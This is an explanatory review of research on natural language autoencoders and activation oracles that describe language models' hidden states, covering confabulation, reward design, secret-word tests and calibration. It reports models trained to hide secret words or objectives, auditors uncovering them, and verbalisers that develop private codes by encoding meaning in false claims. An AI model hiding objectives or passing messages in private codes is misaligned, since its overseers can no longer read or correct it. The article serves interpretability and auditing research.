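The FVE is 0 if every estimate is the average state, h̄, and 1 if reconstruction is perfect. If the states' average squared distance is 0.5 from h̄ and 0.15 from their estimates, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their reconstructions missed 20 to 40 percent of the variance. Leaving a direction out of a description barely lowers the FVE if states vary little along it, even if later layers depend on that direction.

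The verbaliser first has to learn to write readable text. Claude Opus 4.5 read truncated texts and guessed which features a model would need to predict the next token. Training both copies on these guesses and the matching hidden states gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then made the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that led to good reconstructions. Without the first stage, some runs produced garbled text even though the FVE kept rising.

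### A model that answered English prompts in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language. In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian at positions before the word "vodka", an obvious candidate for the trigger. A hidden state can't depend on later tokens, so "vodka" could not have caused these early references. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker.

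Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian, so the switch did not require that word. "Vodka" may still have been one of several sufficient cues, as in the "or" function. Detecting a cue that only makes a Russian answer more likely would take repeated runs.

The decoded descriptions suggested that the user's apparent first language was relevant, while the edit tested the word "vodka". The edit ruled out a competing explanation, but because it did not change the model's representation of the user, it couldn't show that the model used that representation.

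The researchers also counted the languages mentioned in the descriptions for five conversations where the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model wrote in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. A verbaliser that mentioned foreign languages at random would not produce this pattern.

Because the references were so persistent and began before any plausible cue, the researchers suspected faulty training examples. If someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, a model trained on them would learn to guess that language from slight traces in the English. The researchers later found training data of this kind. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls this data the cause. That is probably right,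 since the descriptions had led to a specific prediction about the training data, which is outside the model. Retraining without the faulty examples would test this directly.

An oracle would have been less convincing here. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that someone would first have had to think of the right question, and that an oracle asked whether the user seems Russian could say yes because the question suggests it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that, for the same hidden states, AI monitors were somewhat worse at picking out the true account from a released oracle's answer to a general request than from an autoencoder's description.

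### Editing a description to change the output

The reconstructor also makes it possible to test whether the model uses what a description mentions. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". At the line break, the descriptions already mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They rebuilt a state from each version and added the difference, Δ, to the model's real state at the line break:

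Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

When α was 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole state with the edited reconstruction changed the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the plan, but not in Opus 4.6.

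A vector made from text full of the word "mouse" might make the model more likely to write "mouse" even if it had not planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers led to a penalty instead of a reward. The resulting vector produced more odd answers than a random vector did, even though the edit changed only the words about reward. A vector from an unrelated edit to the same description would be a stricter control than a random one. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

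Researchers can also change the input and check whether the descriptions change as expected. In 11 evaluations of Opus 4.6, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts to look more like real requests. In all 11, descriptions that mentioned a test became less common or stayed equally common, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

### False claims in useful descriptions

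One description of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Researchers call such inventions confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about its details. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, report that for Opus 4.6, 64 percent of claims about themes were true, compared with 28 percent for named entities and 24 percent for details. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for repeated themes.

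*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) separately measured the usefulness and truth of descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model that saw only the description correctly answered 79.4 to 85.7 percent of questions about properties of the source text, such as its topic, sentiment or tense. When the same model compared the descriptions with the source texts, it judged 76.3 to 92.6 percent of the claims to be unsupported or contradicted.

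A description can be mostly false and still be useful. One source text gave the real name of a person whose stage name is Jonn Hart. The description contained three names, all wrong, but it conveyed that the text was about somebody's real name.

The high error rates apply only to claims about the source text. Lek and colleagues excluded claims about the model's internal processing, which can't be checked against the source, so the figures don't measure how often descriptions are wrong about what the model is doing.

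They also retrained autoencoders for three open models. As the FVE rose, so did an index that combines unsupported or contradicted claims with writing defects, with correlations of 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96. Zhang and Turner saw the share of plausible claims fall from 21 to 7.6 percent during reinforcement learning on a Qwen model, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in the Claude models. Anything that rises steadily during training will correlate with the FVE, so these correlations don't prove that better reconstruction requires more confabulation.

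The descriptions also became more informative. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that give opposite answers to a question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give opposite answers to the question of who lent the book. Without a description, the judge could only guess. With the right description, it typically assigned the correct answer a probability of 60–67 percent at the start of reinforcement learning and 68–82 percent later.

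### Why the training permits false claims

The loss compares only hidden states, so training doesn't check whether a description is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can contain enough information to identify a state and still describe it wrongly.

Many false claims in a description have almost no effect on reconstruction. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took 1,517 specific claims from a released Qwen autoencoder's descriptions and changed them one at a time. Only about 2 percent of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse, though the true share could be higher because the test isn't very sensitive. Paraphrasing whole descriptions did little harm, but masking their content words ruined the reconstruction, so the reconstruction score depends mostly on the gist.

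Much of the useful information may be in the last paragraph of a description, which usually quotes the final token. When Zhang and Turner used only these last paragraphs for the first stage of training, the autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for full descriptions.

A false claim can also help reconstruction. Suppose the verbaliser writes "the sender is angry" whenever an email has a deadline today. The reconstructor can learn that this phrase signals a deadline today and rebuild the state correctly, even if the sender is calm. Dingeto found such private codes in all five standard training runs on artificial texts with known content. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of them.

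Zhang and Turner even used deliberately false statements for the first stage of training. After reinforcement learning, the FVE was 0.68, almost the same as for the normal autoencoder, although 99.3 percent of the claims were implausible. The descriptions still tended to quote the final token correctly, which may explain part of the result. Training does remove useless text, however. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every initial description, it disappeared within 100 steps.

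Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so they found little evidence of codes. These tests can detect codes that depend on exact wording, but not codes made of false claims, because a false claim such as "the sender is angry" would carry the same private meaning in French.

### Rewarding descriptions that rule out alternatives

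Lek and colleagues identify another weakness, that the loss can fail to reward a true and informative description. If the state h and the guess u both have length 1, the expected error is

E ‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2 · (μ·u)

where μ is the average of all the states that fit the description. The best guess points in the direction of μ and has an error of 2 − 2‖μ‖. The reward therefore depends only on the average.

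Suppose h is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out the last two, but the average of the first two is (0, 0), the same as the average of all four. The error therefore remains 2, and the description receives no extra reward.

The alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the state along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. Suppose the true state is (1, 0), the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 in each coordinate, and the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.5). Given only this copy, the probability is 51 percent for (1, 0) and 44 percent for (0, 1). The best estimate lies between them and has a squared error of 0.44. Adding the description "horizontal" raises the probability of (1, 0) to 96 percent and reduces the error to 0.01. Training uses many noise levels, because an almost clean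 copy makes the description unnecessary, while pure noise leaves the reconstructor with only the description, as in the original problem.

The table compares Flow-NLA with the standard method. "False claims" stands for those that the source text contradicts or doesn't support.

| Model | Classification accuracy, standard | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA | False claims, standard | False claims, Flow-NLA |
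|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% | 80.3% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 83.8% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA made descriptions more truthful with little change in classification accuracy, but most claims were still false by this measure. The share of false claims under Flow-NLA stayed near or below its level at the end of the first training stage, so much of the confabulation probably comes from that stage. The new reward still measures how well a description predicts the state, not whether it is true. The four-direction example shows why training may neglect accurate information, but it doesn't explain why a verbaliser invents names.

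Dingeto instead trains the model under study so that a linear probe can decode chosen content from its hidden states. In a small Pythia model, the probe separated true claims about that content from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without this training. The method works only for content chosen in advance.

### Whether descriptions reveal more than the input

Even a true description may contain nothing new, because the verbaliser could recover the input text from the hidden states and describe that, or add facts from its own training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities.

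One study tested verbalisers on factual questions about subjects mentioned in a text, such as which currency a country uses. A verbaliser based on Llama 3.1 8B answered 64 percent correctly from the hidden states, and ordinary Llama got the same score from the text. With Ministral 8B, the verbaliser got 61 percent and the ordinary model got 68 percent from the text. In another experiment, a model learned to recover the text from Llama's hidden states, and answers based on the recovered text were about as good as the verbaliser's on most kinds of question. Success at such tasks therefore doesn't show that a verbaliser has found anything beyond the input.

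A stricter test uses facts that only the model under study has been trained on. Li and colleagues fine-tuned that model on biographies of invented people with invented home countries and favourite foods. The verbalisers answered none of the questions about them correctly. The researchers then trained only the verbaliser on these facts. It gave the invented facts as answers to 12 to 45 percent of the questions, depending on the topic, when it should have scored zero because the model under study had no information about these people.

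Oracles with broader training do somewhat better. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods and sports, then took hidden states from a sentence that contained only the person's name. Their oracles for open models answered about 14 percent of questions correctly, up from about 5 percent without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 percent correctly.

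Tests with secret words provide clearer evidence. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, took the hidden states from prompts such as "Hint me", before the model had given any hints. The prompts were the same for all 20 secret words, so an oracle that only recovered the prompt's text could be right at most 5 percent of the time. Their four oracles were right 17 to 65 percent of the time, depending on the oracle and on how the researchers obtained the answer.

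Autoencoders can reveal secret words too. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied them, without retraining, to 12 models that each concealed the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions named the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues subtracted the original model's hidden states from the fine-tuned model's and described the difference, which revealed the secret word for most of the models.

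### Predicting what an edit will do

If descriptions revealed which features a model relies on, they should help predict which edits to a prompt will change its behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on behaviour found in ordinary use. For example, when asked to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min), Gemma-3-27B misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, which doesn't affect what the code computes, the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

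The researchers collected many such edits and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether each would change the behaviour. An edit counted as a change if it moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as no change if it moved it by at most 15. Giving Claude access to an oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder did not improve its predictions. These tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly presented the feature as the cause for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour. This fits the tools' training, which rewards information about the state rather than about what later layers do with it.

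The same tools can help find objectives that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. In one Anthropic test, an AI auditor with a natural language autoencoder found a model's hidden objective in 12 to 15 percent of attempts without seeing the training data. Auditors with other tools succeeded in less than 3 percent.

### How far to trust an oracle's answer

Wrong answers do less harm if each answer comes with a reliable estimate of its chance of being right. Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that 80 percent of the answers given 80 percent confidence are correct. Torrielli and colleagues used the secret-word test to compare five ways of estimating confidence, with 6,000 questions for each oracle and method.

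The table gives the range over four oracles. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers with similar confidence. AUROC here measures how well the confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative probability of 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
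| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of rating its confidence "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| A number that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

The written numbers were useless; the oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time. Comparing candidate words worked best, partly because most wrong free-text answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of these cases, the oracle still gave the right word the highest probability among the 20 candidates.

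But someone investigating an unfamiliar model usually has no list of candidates, and if the right answer isn't on the list, this method picks a wrong one. Agreement among samples needs no list, and five known secret words were enough to choose a good sampling temperature. However, agreement measures only how consistent an oracle's answers are. An oracle that repeats a fact from its own training, as Li and colleagues' verbalisers did, could give the same answer every time and still be wrong about the model under study. The secret-word test can't detect this problem, because nothing in the oracle's training indicates which word each model hides.
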